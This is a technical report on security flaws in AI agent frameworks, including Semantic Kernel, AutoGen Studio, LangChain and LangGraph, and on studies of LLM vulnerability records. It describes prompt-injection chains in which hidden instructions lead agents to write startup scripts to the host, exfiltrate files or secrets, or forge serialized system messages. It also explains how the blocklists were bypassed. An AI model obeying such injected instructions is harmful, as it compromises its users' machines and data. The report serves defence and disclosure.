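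The severity scores differ as well, with 10 in MITRE's record and 9.9 in Microsoft's entry, although both rate every component of the score identically. (The CVSS formula gives 9.9 for those ratings.)

### Why the blocklist failed

Semantic Kernel's developers had foreseen that a filter might contain harmful code, so they added a validator to check each one before it ran. The validator parsed the filter into an abstract syntax tree, a representation of code in which every name, comparison or function call is a separate node. It rejected any filter that was not a single lambda expression, or that contained a dangerous name, such as that of a function that opens files or executes code. Filters that passed ran with Python's built-in functions removed.

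The attack got through all of these defenses. It was a valid lambda expression with the harmful code inside, and it used no names on the list. Removing the built-in functions didn't stop it, because Python code can get from a value to its type, and from there to other types. The attack started with an ordinary value and followed these links to a class that can import modules, then used that class to load a module that runs system commands. The researchers also noticed that the validator ignored lookups written in square brackets, though they didn't need that gap.

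Adding the missing names would have stopped this attack but perhaps not the next one. Let D be the set of expressions that can do harm and B the set that the validator rejects. The blocklist is safe only if

D ⊆ B

To establish that, its author has to know everything in D, which changes with the version of Python and with the libraries a program has loaded, since each new class may offer another route. An allowlist instead defines a set A of expressions to accept, and it is safe if

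A ∩ D = ∅

With an allowlist, the developer has to understand only A, the set of permitted operations, which is manageable if A contains only comparisons and logical operations on text and numbers. Mistakes also do less harm. Leaving something off an allowlist blocks an honest user's search, and somebody will probably complain, whereas an omission from a blocklist can let an attacker in.

The repair in version 1.39.4 has four parts.

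| Check | What it does |
|---|---|
| Types of node | Accepts only constructs considered safe, such as comparisons, boolean logic, arithmetic and literal values |
| Function calls | Accepts calls only to functions on a list of safe ones |
| Bare names | Lets the filter refer to the record (x) and to nothing else by name |
| Attributes | Rejects the attributes that lead from a value to its type and on to other types |

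The first three checks are allowlists. The check on attributes is still a blocklist, probably because field names such as "city" vary between applications and the framework can't list them all. A gap in this blocklist should matter less than before, since an attacker would also need to get a forbidden function call past the other checks. The public advisory, GitLab's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026), understates the change by describing the linked code only as blocking dangerous attribute names, which sounds like a longer version of the list that had just failed.

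Microsoft doesn't mention escaping quotation marks in its account of the repair. If the framework still copies the argument into the filter unchanged, an attacker could use permitted comparisons to make the filter match records it should exclude. That could expose one customer's documents to another in a store that relies on the filter to separate them, though it would hardly matter for hotel data.

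Incomplete blocklists have continued to appear in agent software. On 5 November 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-113663* (2026) reported a command-injection flaw in the open-source agent framework ag2, with a score of 8.8. It classified the flaw under the standard category for incomplete lists of disallowed inputs. The flaw affects versions from 0.13.2 up to, but not including, 1.1.1.

### A download helper among the tools

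The second Semantic Kernel flaw, CVE-2026-25592, could be exploited without malformed text. The framework has a plugin that lets an agent run Python in an isolated sandbox in Microsoft's cloud. The sandbox has its own file system, so code running there can't touch the host, the machine that runs the agent. The plugin also has upload and download functions, which run on the host and let developers move files in and out of the sandbox.

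In the .NET version of the framework, developers mark a function with the `[KernelFunction]` attribute to offer it to the model as a tool. The download function had this attribute by mistake, so the framework sent the model the function's name and parameters along with those of the intended tools. One parameter was the path for saving the file on the host, and the function accepted any path.

Microsoft describes an attack in which an injected instruction makes the agent write a harmful script inside the sandbox, where the script cannot affect the host. A second instruction makes the agent download the script into the host's Windows Startup folder, and Windows runs it the next time a user signs in. The sandbox works as intended, and the agent moves the file out of it using a function that has permission to do so.

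Uploads had a similar weakness in both the Python and .NET versions. An injected instruction could make the agent copy a private file, such as a login key, from the host into the sandbox.

As with Hardy's compiler, the file name was perfectly valid, so a check for suspicious syntax would have found nothing.

The fix removed the attribute that exposes the download function to the model, so the model can no longer call it. Developers can still call it from their own code. For them, Microsoft added a check that resolves the path to its full form and then compares it with a list of permitted directories. Resolving the path first catches paths that start in a permitted directory but lead outside it. Similar protection for uploads is off unless developers turn it on.

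MITRE's *Semantic Kernel has an Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026) lists versions of the .NET library before 1.71.0 as affected. Only applications that use the sandbox plugin are exposed, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026). Wiz's *CVE-2026-25592* also lists versions of the Python package before 1.39.3, which would fit the upload problem, though Microsoft's instructions for checking exposure mention only .NET. The MITRE record suggests that developers who can't upgrade at once intercept each call to the two functions and check its path against an allowlist.

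### Whether anyone used the flaws

No public report describes an attacker using either Semantic Kernel flaw, but the evidence that neither has been exploited is limited. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, listed exploitation as "none" in its assessments of both flaws, but it made them in February 2026, within three days of each CVE record's publication. Microsoft's database entry from March also lists the search flaw as not exploited and rates exploitation as unlikely.

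CISA's "none" is supposed to mean no known attacks and no public demonstration. But MITRE's record of the LLMMathChain flaw contained "none" in February 2025, well over a year after NVIDIA published a working demonstration. The Semantic Kernel entries are now out of date in the same way, because Microsoft released its vulnerable hotel agent in May as a public hacking exercise.

A company that ran an affected version would have to look for traces on its own machines, such as an agent's process starting a command line. Microsoft supplies sample searches and advises covering the whole period before the upgrade, but the samples go back only 30 days. A company that installed the fix in February and read the report in May would have to extend them, which it could do only if it still had the logs.

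### A web page that reached AutoGen Studio

In June 2026 Microsoft described an attack on AutoGen Studio in which the model never handles the harmful command. AutoGen Studio is a web interface for experimenting with agents built on AutoGen. It runs as a server on the developer's computer, where it can start MCP servers as local programs. A page in the developer's browser controls these launches through a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so the page and AutoGen Studio can exchange messages.

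The researchers used AutoGen to build an ordinary-looking agent that opens a web address in an automated browser and summarises the page. They gave it the address of a page they had written. A script in the page connected to AutoGen Studio on the same computer, and within seconds the calculator opened under the developer's account. The technique, which Microsoft calls AutoJack, depended on three weaknesses.

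The server accepted connections only if they appeared to come from the local machine. It checked this using the Origin header, which a browser sets to the site that a page came from. Microsoft argues that an agent's browser defeats the check because it runs on the same machine as the server. This explanation seems incomplete, because Microsoft also says the check would stop a hostile page in a developer's own browser on that machine, since the header would contain the hostile site. It doesn't explain why the agent's browser would send a different header for the same page. The check is certainly useless against an agent that can run its own networking code, which can put anything in the header.

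Authentication should also have stopped the connection. AutoGen Studio can require developers to sign in, but its authentication code skipped the MCP addresses on the assumption that the code handling those connections would do its own check, which it did not. The MCP addresses therefore stayed open even when sign-in protected the rest of the interface.

The last weakness was that the connection request contained the command for starting an MCP server, and AutoGen Studio ran the command without checking that it would start one.

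The model's output only directed the framework to open a page, as the user had asked. A filter on tool arguments would have received only a web address. Microsoft says that its prompt-injection detector could catch text that lures an agent to a hostile page, but that it doesn't intercept the page's script.

Few people were exposed to the flaw. Microsoft said that the vulnerable code had never been part of a release on PyPI, the public index from which most developers install Python packages. The Hacker News (2026) found that the stable version, 0.4.2.2, did not contain the code, but two pre-release builds, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2, did. Python's installer fetches pre-releases only on request. The flaw affected only those two builds and copies that developers had compiled from the unreleased code on GitHub. When The Hacker News wrote, both builds were still available on PyPI, and there was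 no fixed build to replace them. The outlet reported no attacks.

In the repaired code (commit b047730 on GitHub), the server no longer accepts a command in the connection request. It stores the command beforehand under a one-time identifier, and the MCP addresses now go through normal authentication. The authentication helps less if a developer has left sign-in off, which AutoGen Studio allows. Microsoft recommends that other developers keep an allowlist of the programs that may run as MCP servers, but its description of the repair doesn't mention one. Microsoft also advises keeping AutoGen Studio away from agents that browse untrusted pages, which would protect against similar mistakes in other local services.

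### SQL injection in LlamaIndex's connectors

A framework's connectors to other products can also contain injection flaws. MITRE's *SQL Injection in run-llama/llama_index* (2025), the record for CVE-2025-1793, covers several of LlamaIndex's connectors to vector databases. An attacker could use them to read and write data with SQL, possibly including other users' data, depending on how the application used the library. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8 and affects versions before 0.12.28. Wiz's *CVE-2025-1793* lists eight connectors, including those for ClickHouse, Couchbase, Oracle's database and SingleStore.

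MITRE doesn't mention a model in its record. If an application passes a user's text straight to a vulnerable connector, the attack is ordinary SQL injection. If a model supplies the search values, as in the hotel finder, its output could reach the same code, but an attacker would have to manipulate that output. The standard remedy for SQL injection applies in both cases.

CISA recorded in June 2025 that a public demonstration of this flaw existed. Each connector has to translate the framework's general search request into the language of a particular database, and eight connectors in the same library did this incorrectly.

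### Whether the model can be a security boundary

In each case, untrusted text travels from a source to a sink, usually through a model and code that interprets the model's output.

| Case | Source | Output of the model | What the surrounding code does | Sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMMathChain | User's question | Python code | Passes it on unchanged | Python interpreter |
| Semantic Kernel search | User's prompt or other text the agent reads | Name of a city | Inserts it into a line of Python | `eval()` |
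| Semantic Kernel download | The same | File path | Passes it on unchecked | Writing a file on the host |
| AutoJack | Web page | Decision to open the page | Lets the page's script connect | Starting a program |
| LlamaIndex connectors | Text that reaches a search | Search values, if a model is involved | Inserts them into SQL | Database |

Problems arise when the code that parses a model's output checks its form but not its content. A tool schema that requires a string accepts "Paris", but it also accepts a string that attacks the hotel finder. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) treats functions offered to a model as places where model output may reach a dangerous operation, and cites the two LangChain flaws as evidence that this happens in practice.

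Microsoft concludes that "your LLM is not a security boundary" and that developers should treat any tool argument a model can influence as if an attacker had written it. After its work on LangChain, NVIDIA had already recommended treating all model output as potentially malicious. NVIDIA researchers Lynch and Harang (2025) had also warned developers in *From Prompts to Pwns*, at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, that attackers might control the model behind an agent.

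The repairs are the best argument for this view. None of them changed a model. The repaired download function is out of an attacker's reach even if the attacker dictates every word the model writes, and training a model to resist injection can't offer that kind of assurance. Microsoft's finding is also unusually credible in one respect, since the company was reporting flaws in its own product and the fixes are public. (The same report recommends Microsoft's security products for detecting attacks, where it has an obvious interest.)

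Microsoft slightly overstates its case when it says the model "isn't the issue". A model that refused to copy a strange string into the city field would have stopped the hotel attack, and players in the company's own exercise must first get past the agent's "natural language defenses". A more resistant model can reduce the number of successful attacks, but it is a poor sole defense because an attacker who fails can reword the prompt and try again.

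The rule is also easier to follow for some tools than for others. Code can check a city against a list of cities, or a file path against a list of directories. But a refund tool may receive a real order number and a correct amount, and the refund is still wrong if the request came from a sentence in someone else's support ticket. A browsing agent has to open addresses that nobody has approved, and a tool like PALChain has to run programs that nobody has seen. For tools like these, a developer has to restrict what the tool can do, for instance by running it in a sandbox, and make sure the model can't call functions that give access to anything outside it.

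By its May report, Microsoft had already found similar flaws in other companies' frameworks, and other researchers soon reported some too. In August 2026, researchers from the security company Check Point disclosed 11 vulnerabilities in six agent frameworks, including LangChain, AutoGen and Google's Agent Development Kit, according to Callahan's *Agent Frameworks Fail Security Boundary Test*. Google at first declined to call its case a bug. The flaws included long-known types such as path traversal, which was also behind the download flaw, and insecure deserialization. With insecure deserialization, which has also affected LangChain, hostile text in saved data does no harm until the framework loads it again.

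## Case reports of frameworks turning stored data back into objects

An agent needs saved state to continue a conversation the next day, resume after an interruption or recover from a crash. LangChain gives all three as reasons for its persistence features. Applications also keep traces, which record each step for debugging. Some cache model answers because repeated calls take time and cost money, as LangChain notes in an older reference. Much of this saved data contains text from customers, web pages and models.

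When a framework serializes an object for storage, it records the object's type as well as its words, so that the program that deserializes it can rebuild the right kind of object, such as a user's message, a model's message or a prompt template. The saved text names a class (the definition of one kind of object) and gives the arguments for building it. Anyone who can write that text can influence what the program builds. LangChain now warns developers using *load* that saved data "crosses a trust boundary" and that they should treat it as "executable configuration".

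Developers can easily overlook this boundary because the data seems to be their own. A programmer who would never load a stranger's file may see no problem in loading a saved conversation, half of it written by a stranger, from the company's database.

### A reserved key in LangChain

LangChain marks its own saved objects with the key "lc". `dumps()` saves an object as text, `dumpd()` saves it as a Python dictionary, and `loads()` and `load()` turn the respective results back into objects. The loaders treat a dictionary containing the "lc" marker as a saved object and leave other dictionaries as plain data.

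Suppose a program saves some customer data that includes this harmless dictionary:

```
{"lc": 1, "type": "constructor",
 "id": ["langchain_core", "messages", "ai", "AIMessage"],
 "kwargs": {"content": "Hello"}}
```

It has the form of a saved message in which the model says "Hello". Until December 2025, `dumpd()` copied such a dictionary unchanged, and `load()` then built a message from it. The loader had no way to tell it from a real saved message. Only the saving function could do that, because at that point one was still an object and the other a dictionary. The repaired function wraps the customer's dictionary:

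```
{"__lc_escaped__": {"lc": 1, "type": "constructor", ...}}
```

The loader removes the wrapper and returns the contents as plain data. For any dictionary d of ordinary data, the two functions should satisfy

load(dumpd(d)) = d

and the missing wrapper broke this rule whenever d contained a convincing imitation of a saved object.

Yarden Porat, then a researcher at the security company Cyata, reported the flaw, now CVE-2025-68664, on 4 December 2025. In an account published by Cyata (2025), Porat describes starting with the loading functions because deserialization was an obvious target. Porat took a long time to notice that the fault was in the saving code, which by then had been missing a step for two and a half years.

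LangChain's maintainers published an advisory on 23 December. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, reproduces it with a severity score of 9.3. The advisory is a firmer source on what the flaw affects than the post by Cyata, which sells security products for agents and promotes them at the end of the post. However, Cyata's post explains attack routes that the maintainers leave out. A milder assessment from January 2026 in NVD, the American government's vulnerability database, gives a score of 8.2 under the CVSS formula because it assumes that the damage stays within the vulnerable component.

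### From injected text to the loader

An attacker doesn't need access to the database. LangChain attaches two dictionaries to a model's message, `additional_kwargs` and `response_metadata`, for extra details about the response. According to the maintainers, the most common attack goes through these fields:

1. The attacker puts an instruction in something the model will read, such as the shop's old teapot ticket.
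2. The model's response includes a structure with the "lc" marker, which ends up in one of the two dictionaries.
3. The application streams the response or saves the conversation, and the framework serializes the message without escaping the structure.
4. The framework loads the message again and builds the object that the structure describes.

The second step is the least certain. If the model writes the structure as part of an ordinary sentence, it remains a string through saving and loading, and the loader ignores it unless some code first parses it into a dictionary. Frameworks do parse some model output, such as the arguments of tool calls, so the route is plausible. But the maintainers wrote the dictionary by hand in their demonstration, which doesn't involve a model. Their printed code also passes text to `load()`, which expects a parsed object, when it should use `loads()`. Cyata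 writes that a single prompt can trigger the whole sequence, but it withheld a working exploit to give companies time to upgrade. Neither source gives a success rate for any model.

The maintainers list 12 affected uses of the library.

| Purpose | Affected use |
|---|---|
| Streaming and logging | `astream_events` version 1; `astream_log` |
| Conversation history | `RunnableWithMessageHistory` |
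| Caching | Caches from the langchain-community package, if they contain untrusted model output |
| Storing documents | `InMemoryVectorStore.load()`; `create_lc_store` or `create_kv_docstore`; `MultiVectorRetriever` with a byte store |
| Loading shared or recorded material | Configurations from the LangChain Hub; `StringRunEvaluatorChain`; `LangSmithRunChatLoader` |
| Calling the functions directly | Saving untrusted data and loading it again; loading untrusted data from elsewhere |

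In several of these cases the developer never calls a loading function, because the framework calls one internally. Cyata describes the affected uses as extremely common and cites about 98 million downloads of LangChain in a month. However, download counts include repeated automatic installations and don't show which features an application uses. Version 2 of `astream_events` was not vulnerable.

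### Secrets, objects and code

Passwords and API keys were the easiest things to steal. A saved connection to a model shouldn't contain its API key, so LangChain saves a placeholder with the key's name and fills in the value on loading. The value can come from a list the developer supplies or from an environment variable, a setting that the operating system passes to a program. Developers often keep API keys in environment variables, and before the fix LangChain looked there by default. An attacker's placeholder could name any environment variable, and the loader would put its value into the loaded data.

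The attacker still had to get the secret value out, which would be simple if the application returned the loaded data to the user, for instance in a conversation. Cyata also found a method that worked even if the attacker couldn't see any output. The loader could build a connector to Amazon's Bedrock model service, which made a web request as soon as it was created. The attacker could choose the address and have the loader put a secret in the request.

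The maintainers and Cyata disagree about whether that class was available. In the advisory, the maintainers say the loader is limited to three groups of packages, which don't include the Amazon connector. Cyata lists the Amazon package among those allowed by default. LangChain's current documentation supports Cyata on the general point, warning that the broadest allowlist includes other companies' model connectors and that an attacker could direct their requests.

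The loader could build a prompt template in Jinja2, a template language that can run Python, but any code in it would run only if the application later filled in the template. Porat suspected that loading alone could run code in some other way but hadn't confirmed one.

### The repair and what it missed

LangChain fixed the flaw in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 of langchain-core. OSV's list of affected versions covers only the older series, while NVD's covers both, so a scanner that relies only on OSV's entry could pass version 1.0.0 as safe.

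The maintainers also changed three loading defaults. LangChain no longer looks for secrets in environment variables, it builds only classes from its core package, and it rejects Jinja2 templates. These restrictions would have reduced the damage even without the escaping. Developers can still turn each one off.

The JavaScript version of LangChain had the same fault in its `toJSON()` method, tracked as CVE-2025-68665. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68665* (2025) scores it 8.6 and lists 0.3.80 and 1.1.8 as the fixed versions of the core package. The maintainers added the same wrapper and stopped loading secrets from the environment by default. GCVE's *GHSA-R399-636X-V7F6* (2025) records that they also limited how deeply data can be nested, because very deep nesting could crash a program. They warned that LangGraph's saved snapshots might be affected too.

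Porat later found a way around the escaping in the Python version. A faulty check for secret placeholders let some dictionaries avoid the wrapper and reach the loader as objects. The maintainers fixed this in May 2026 along with a related flaw, CVE-2026-44843 (score 8.2). Three features from the December list, the two for streaming and logging and the one for conversation history, were still loading data with the broadest allowlist. OSV's *GHSA-pjwx-r37v-7724* (2026) gives the fixed versions as 0.3.85 and 1.3.3. The maintainers deprecated all three, describing them as older code they no longer recommended for new applications.

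An attacker can exploit CVE-2026-44843 without stealing anything, by submitting a dictionary that the loader turns into a system message. If the application stores that message in the conversation history, the model will later read the attacker's words as the developer's instructions. The attack succeeds only if the application accepts structured data from users and passes it unchecked to an affected feature. An application that first converts every submission to plain text is unlikely to be exposed.

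LangChain describes its current default, the core allowlist, as still unsafe for untrusted input, because even permitted classes can take harmful arguments. It recommends allowing only message classes for such input. That prevents a saved message from opening a network connection, but it wouldn't prevent a forged message from entering the history.

### Untrusted templates and untrusted values

A prompt template can also cause text to act as code. Normally the developer writes the template, such as "Customer's question: {question}", and the customer supplies only the value. LangChain inserts any braces in that value as ordinary characters. Letting the customer write the template is dangerous because LangChain then interprets what is in the braces.

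In Mustache, one of LangChain's template formats, a placeholder could follow links between Python objects. For a message called "question", `{{question.__class__.__name__}}` produced "HumanMessage", the name of its type. That output is harmless, but a longer path could reach a program's environment variables if the application had passed suitable objects to the template. The attack on Semantic Kernel's hotel search followed similar links, but in LangChain the attacker could only read data, because neither Mustache nor LangChain's simpler f-string format can call functions.

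OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1518* (2026) records this flaw with a score of 8.3 and fixes in versions 0.3.80 and 1.0.7. F-string templates now accept only simple names as placeholders, and Mustache templates can look only inside basic containers such as lists. The maintainers also restricted Jinja2, but removed that restriction in version 1.1.3 because it broke developers' own templates. They advise against accepting Jinja2 templates from users.

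The f-string fix was incomplete because two template classes, for dictionaries and images, skipped the new check. An attacker could also hide a second placeholder inside a format specifier, the part of a placeholder that sets details such as the number of decimal places. The maintainers closed both gaps in April 2026, in versions 0.3.84 and 1.2.28, and gave the flaw a score of only 5.3. They reasoned that applications with user-written templates often supply only simple values, while those that supply complex objects often let only developers control the templates. In OSV's *GHSA-926x-3r5x-gfhw* (2026), they judge the worst case plausible but not representative of LangChain applications.

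The two kinds of flaw can combine. A saved prompt template includes its text, so an attacker who gets the loader to build one also supplies an untrusted template. The loader's new default guards against this for Jinja2 templates.

### Exposed files and saved conversations

*LangDrained* (Tokarev, 2026), a March 2026 report from the data-security company Cyera, brought renewed attention to LangChain. It described the "lc" escaping flaw alongside one that exposed files and one that exposed saved conversations. Only the file flaw was newly public. Tokarev counts all three as Cyera's discoveries, but LangChain's maintainers credit Porat with reporting the "lc" flaw and Tokarev with findings that led to the stricter defaults.

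The file flaw, CVE-2026-34070, affected functions that load a prompt from a configuration. The configuration could give the path of a file containing the template or some examples. The functions accepted only a few file types, such as .txt, .json and .yaml, but opened any path to a file of those types. Tokarev points out that these include common formats for cloud credentials and other settings. An attacker who shared a prompt on a company's platform could therefore make the server read one of its private files into the prompt.

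GitLab's *CVE-2026-34070* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 7.5 and describes the functions as undocumented legacy code, whereas Tokarev calls them documented and public. Version 1.2.22 fixed the flaw and deprecated the functions. The maintainers instead direct developers to `load()` and related functions, which don't read files.

CVE-2025-67644 was an SQL injection flaw in LangGraph's SQLite checkpointer, which stores conversation snapshots in a local database. A program can search the snapshots by metadata, such as a "user_id" of "alice". The code kept the value "alice" separate from the SQL command but copied the field name "user_id" straight into it. Anyone who could choose the field name could add a condition that was always true and retrieve everyone's snapshots.

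The advisory, preserved in OSV's *GHSA-9rwj-6rc7-p77c* (2025), dates from 10 December 2025, more than three months before Tokarev's report. In it, the maintainers note that users who are allowed to choose any field name probably have access to the database already, but concede that the attack could still defeat filters that keep customers' data apart. Each flaw requires a particular feature, and this one also requires an application that exposes the search to users, so Tokarev overstates the risk in writing of paths into "any enterprise LangChain deployment".

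### Code execution from an agent's memory

LangGraph's snapshots have had more serious loading flaws than LangChain's messages.

| Flaw | Severity | What the attacker must control | Possible result | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-64439 | 7.4 | Data that the agent saves | Running code when the snapshot loads | langgraph-checkpoint 3.0.0 |
| CVE-2025-67644 | 7.3 | Field name in a search | Reading other people's snapshots | langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite 3.0.1 |
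| CVE-2026-28277 | 6.8 | Stored bytes | Running code when the snapshot loads | langgraph 1.0.10 |
| CVE-2026-48775 | 6.8 | Stored bytes | Running code when the snapshot loads | langgraph-checkpoint 4.1.1 |

CVE-2025-64439, published in November 2025, also involved an "lc" marker. LangGraph normally saved snapshots in msgpack, a compact binary format. If the data contained an invalid Unicode character, msgpack failed and LangGraph switched to JSON. Its JSON loader would call any Python function named in a marked dictionary. OSV's *GHSA-wwqv-p2pp-99h5* (2025) demonstrates an attack in which one request saves the harmful dictionary, and the code runs when a second, ordinary request loads the saved state. The maintainers responded with an allowlist and stopped saving snapshots as JSON.

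The msgpack loader had a similar weakness, CVE-2026-28277. In March 2026 the maintainers said it would be a problem only after a serious breach, because an attacker would first need to change the stored bytes. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026), they knew of no practical route for an attack in existing deployments and no real attacks.

In June, Porat, who had moved to Check Point, described such a route in *From SQLi to RCE* (2026), which combined the msgpack weakness with the SQLite search flaw. An SQL query can add a made-up row to its results, so the attacker did not have to write to the database. Porat's query returned a false snapshot containing harmful bytes, and LangGraph loaded it like any other.

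This shows that an attacker did not always need write access, but the maintainers' statement may have been correct when they made it. They had fixed the SQLite flaw three months earlier, which broke Porat's attack chain for anyone who had upgraded. The attack also required a company to run its own server with the SQLite checkpointer and let users control the search filter. LangChain's managed service uses a different database and was not vulnerable. A similar search flaw in the Redis checkpointer remained unpatched until February 2026, though Porat didn't demonstrate code execution through it.

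CVE-2026-48775 was also in the JSON loader. New LangGraph snapshots no longer needed the unsafe behavior, but the loader still supported it for old ones. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2573* (2026) notes that removing this support could prevent some snapshots from before October 2025 from loading fully. Because saved data can outlast the code that wrote it, maintainers who want to remove unsafe loading behavior may have to break customers' old conversations.

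LangChain states that its snapshot loader still accepts any Python type it finds unless the developer turns on a strict setting, which it recommends for new applications. LangChain also warns in *JsonPlusSerializer* that an attacker who can write to the database may be able to run code.

### What a model adds to an old weakness

Programmers have known about all these types of flaw for decades. Tokarev compares the "lc" case with Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a popular logging library that let a marker in text meant only to be logged trigger an action. The remedies are also well known: escaping reserved markers, keeping SQL commands separate from their data, checking file paths and restricting which classes a loader can build. Most of the attacks also work without a model, because a person can submit a template, a file path or a search field directly.

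The "lc" flaw differs in that the model can produce the dangerous structure even when a customer can't. In a conventional application, a form that accepts only plain text prevents a customer from submitting a dictionary. In the shop, the customer's email is plain text and would pass a check at the inbox, but the model that reads it can produce structured output, which the framework may parse into a dictionary. The program therefore still needs to escape the model's response when saving it, even if it checks incoming text.

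## What the public vulnerability records show

Between January 2025 and January 2026, GitHub's public database of security advisories gained at least 295 entries that mention language models or the software around them. Each entry lists the affected package and versions, a severity rating and usually one or more types of flaw. Researchers have used such records to find out which types are common, something that detailed analysis of a handful of flaws in LangChain and Semantic Kernel can't establish.

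### Familiar coding errors

The vulnerability types come from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of programming errors. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, found the 295 advisories by searching for keywords such as "llm", "langchain" and "mcp", and counted their CWE labels. Code injection was the most common, with 24. Deserialization of untrusted data and command injection had 22 each, and a narrower label for operating-system command injection had 19. Cross-site scripting, which plants a script in a web page that others open, also had 19. Path traversal had 18 and SQL injection had 11.

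All of these errors are older than language models, and Shifat and colleagues found no new class of weakness specific to LLM systems. But their method makes a new class hard to find, because whoever files an advisory picks from an existing catalogue, and a new kind of flaw may well end up under an old name. The keyword search also returned 35 advisories for packages with little connection to LLMs, and the counts above include them.

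CWE labels don't record whether an attack involved a model, so Shifat and colleagues hand-labelled a random sample of 100 of the other 260 advisories. They used a list of ten risks for LLM applications published by the security non-profit OWASP, and an advisory could get more than one label.

| OWASP category | What it covers | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Compromised models, data, tools or dependencies | 44 |
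| Excessive agency | A model with more autonomy or permissions than is safe | 20 |
| Prompt injection | Input that manipulates a model's behavior or output | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Exposure of confidential or personal data | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use that exhausts computing resources or money | 17 |
| Improper output handling | Use of a model's output without checking it | 12 |
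| Data and model poisoning | Tampering with training or embedding data | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in handling embeddings that let data leak or change | 1 |
| System prompt leakage | Exposure of a system prompt with sensitive contents | 0 |
| Misinformation | False output that looks credible | 0 |

Any flaw in a library is a supply-chain risk to the people who build on it, so the supply-chain label does little to distinguish advisories in a sample made up of packages. The 44 advisories with this label are not all cases of criminals planting malicious packages. The CWE labels that most often accompany it are operating-system command injection (nine times) and missing authentication (six).

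The combinations are more informative. Thirty-seven advisories have several labels. Prompt injection appears with excessive agency in ten, with improper output handling in ten, and with both in seven. In one of the seven, an attacker's prompt influences a tool's arguments, the program fails to check them, and they reach a function that executes commands. This is much the same route as in Semantic Kernel's hotel search. Adding the three categories and correcting for the overlaps gives

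18 + 12 + 20 − 10 − 10 − 8 + 7 = 29

advisories with at least one label that concerns how a model behaves or what a program lets it do. The other 71 are mostly ordinary software flaws in LLM products.

The single advisory for vectors and embeddings is weak evidence of how safe retrieval stores are, because advisories describe defects in particular versions of a package. If someone adds a misleading passage to a shop's ticket archive, there may be no defective version to report.

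Two annotators worked independently, and before they discussed their differences their agreement was 0.76 on Cohen's kappa and 0.95 on Gwet's AC1. Kappa is

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where p₀ is the share of decisions on which the annotators agreed and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Most of the ten categories don't apply to a given advisory, so two people who mostly answer "no" will often agree by chance, and kappa subtracts a lot for this. AC1 estimates chance agreement in a way that is less sensitive to rare labels. Both figures are respectable, but a few different decisions would noticeably change a category with only 12 or 18 advisories.

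### Flaws specific to language models

A larger study seems to contradict the finding that nothing is new. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; since revised) analysed 529 flaws in 77 popular open-source projects and classed 98 of them (18.5%) as specific to LLMs. It placed 50.3% of the 529 in the application layer, which includes chat interfaces, agent frameworks and tool-calling software, and 42.7% in software for training, serving and monitoring models.

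The figures for retrieval come from only five projects. Wang and colleagues found 21 flaws in two retrieval frameworks and eight in three vector databases, compared with 41 in twelve agent frameworks. Retrieval frameworks averaged 10.5 flaws each and agent frameworks 3.4, but one diligent bug hunter working on one of the two retrieval frameworks could account for the difference.

Of the 98 LLM-specific flaws, 54 involve resources such as model files, prompt templates and datasets. Of those, 28 occur when a program deserializes a model file, and a malicious file can run an attacker's code before the model produces any output. Another 16 are in platforms for managing LLM systems, and most of these are missing access checks, which Wang and colleagues concede are "traditional attack vectors". Four concern training spread over several machines.

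The remaining 24, or 4.5% of all 529, arise because a program uses a model's output without validating it. Prompt injection led to code or command injection in eleven of them, to injected database queries in five, to file manipulation in four and to cross-site scripting in three. In the last one, it made a server send requests chosen by the attacker.

The two studies are compatible because a CWE label classifies the programmer's error, while Wang and colleagues classify what caused the problem. One LlamaIndex flaw, CVE-2023-39662, fits both descriptions. LlamaIndex's PandasQueryEngine answers questions about a table by having a model write Python for the data library pandas and then running it, much as LLMMathChain did for arithmetic. OSV's *llama-index vulnerable to arbitrary code execution* (2023) scores the flaw 9.8 and lists versions up to 0.7.13 as affected.

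| Scheme | What it classifies | Label for CVE-2023-39662 |
|---|---|---|
| CWE | The coding error | Injection and code injection |
| Wang and colleagues | The cause | LLM-specific: prompt injection leads to code injection |
| OWASP | How the application is exposed | Prompt injection and improper output handling, going by the definitions |

A programmer repairing the engine can work from the CWE label, since the fix for code injection is the same wherever the code comes from. Someone deciding how to protect a running application also needs to know the cause, because filtering the user's question wouldn't help if the instruction were in the table.

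### Flaws that need a model

*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter test, counting a flaw as "LLM-in-the-loop" only if the attack depends on something a model outputs or decides. The flaw in LangChain's LLMMathChain qualifies. A malicious model file that runs code when loaded doesn't, although Wang and colleagues would call it LLM-specific.

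Ma and colleagues began with 2,888 flaws in 230 projects. Five security researchers traced how each attack worked, set aside 2,772 as unrelated to LLMs, and kept 116 for a benchmark called LiLCVE. In 41 of these, the attack passes through a model. The other 75 are flaws in LLM systems that can be exploited without involving a model. Twenty of the 41 involve running code or expressions that a model wrote, seven involve database queries, and seven involve tool calls or other actions. In four, the program displays model output unsafely, and in three it parses the output unsafely.

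The share of flaws attributed to models varies widely with the definition and the starting collection.

| What the researchers counted | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-specific flaws, according to Wang and colleagues | 98 of 529 | 18.5% |
| Advisories labelled prompt injection by Shifat and colleagues | 18 of 100 | 18% |
| Flaws from unvalidated model output, according to Wang and colleagues | 24 of 529 | 4.5% |
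| Flaws that need a model, in the 230 projects of LiLCVE | 41 of 2,888 | 1.4% |
| Flaws that need a model, in libraries behind Hugging Face applications | 11 of 1,229 | 0.9% |

The last row has the broadest scope. Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, took 3,859 applications from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, traced every library they depended on, and collected the known flaws in those libraries. Most of the libraries are general-purpose, so only a tiny share of the flaws involve models.

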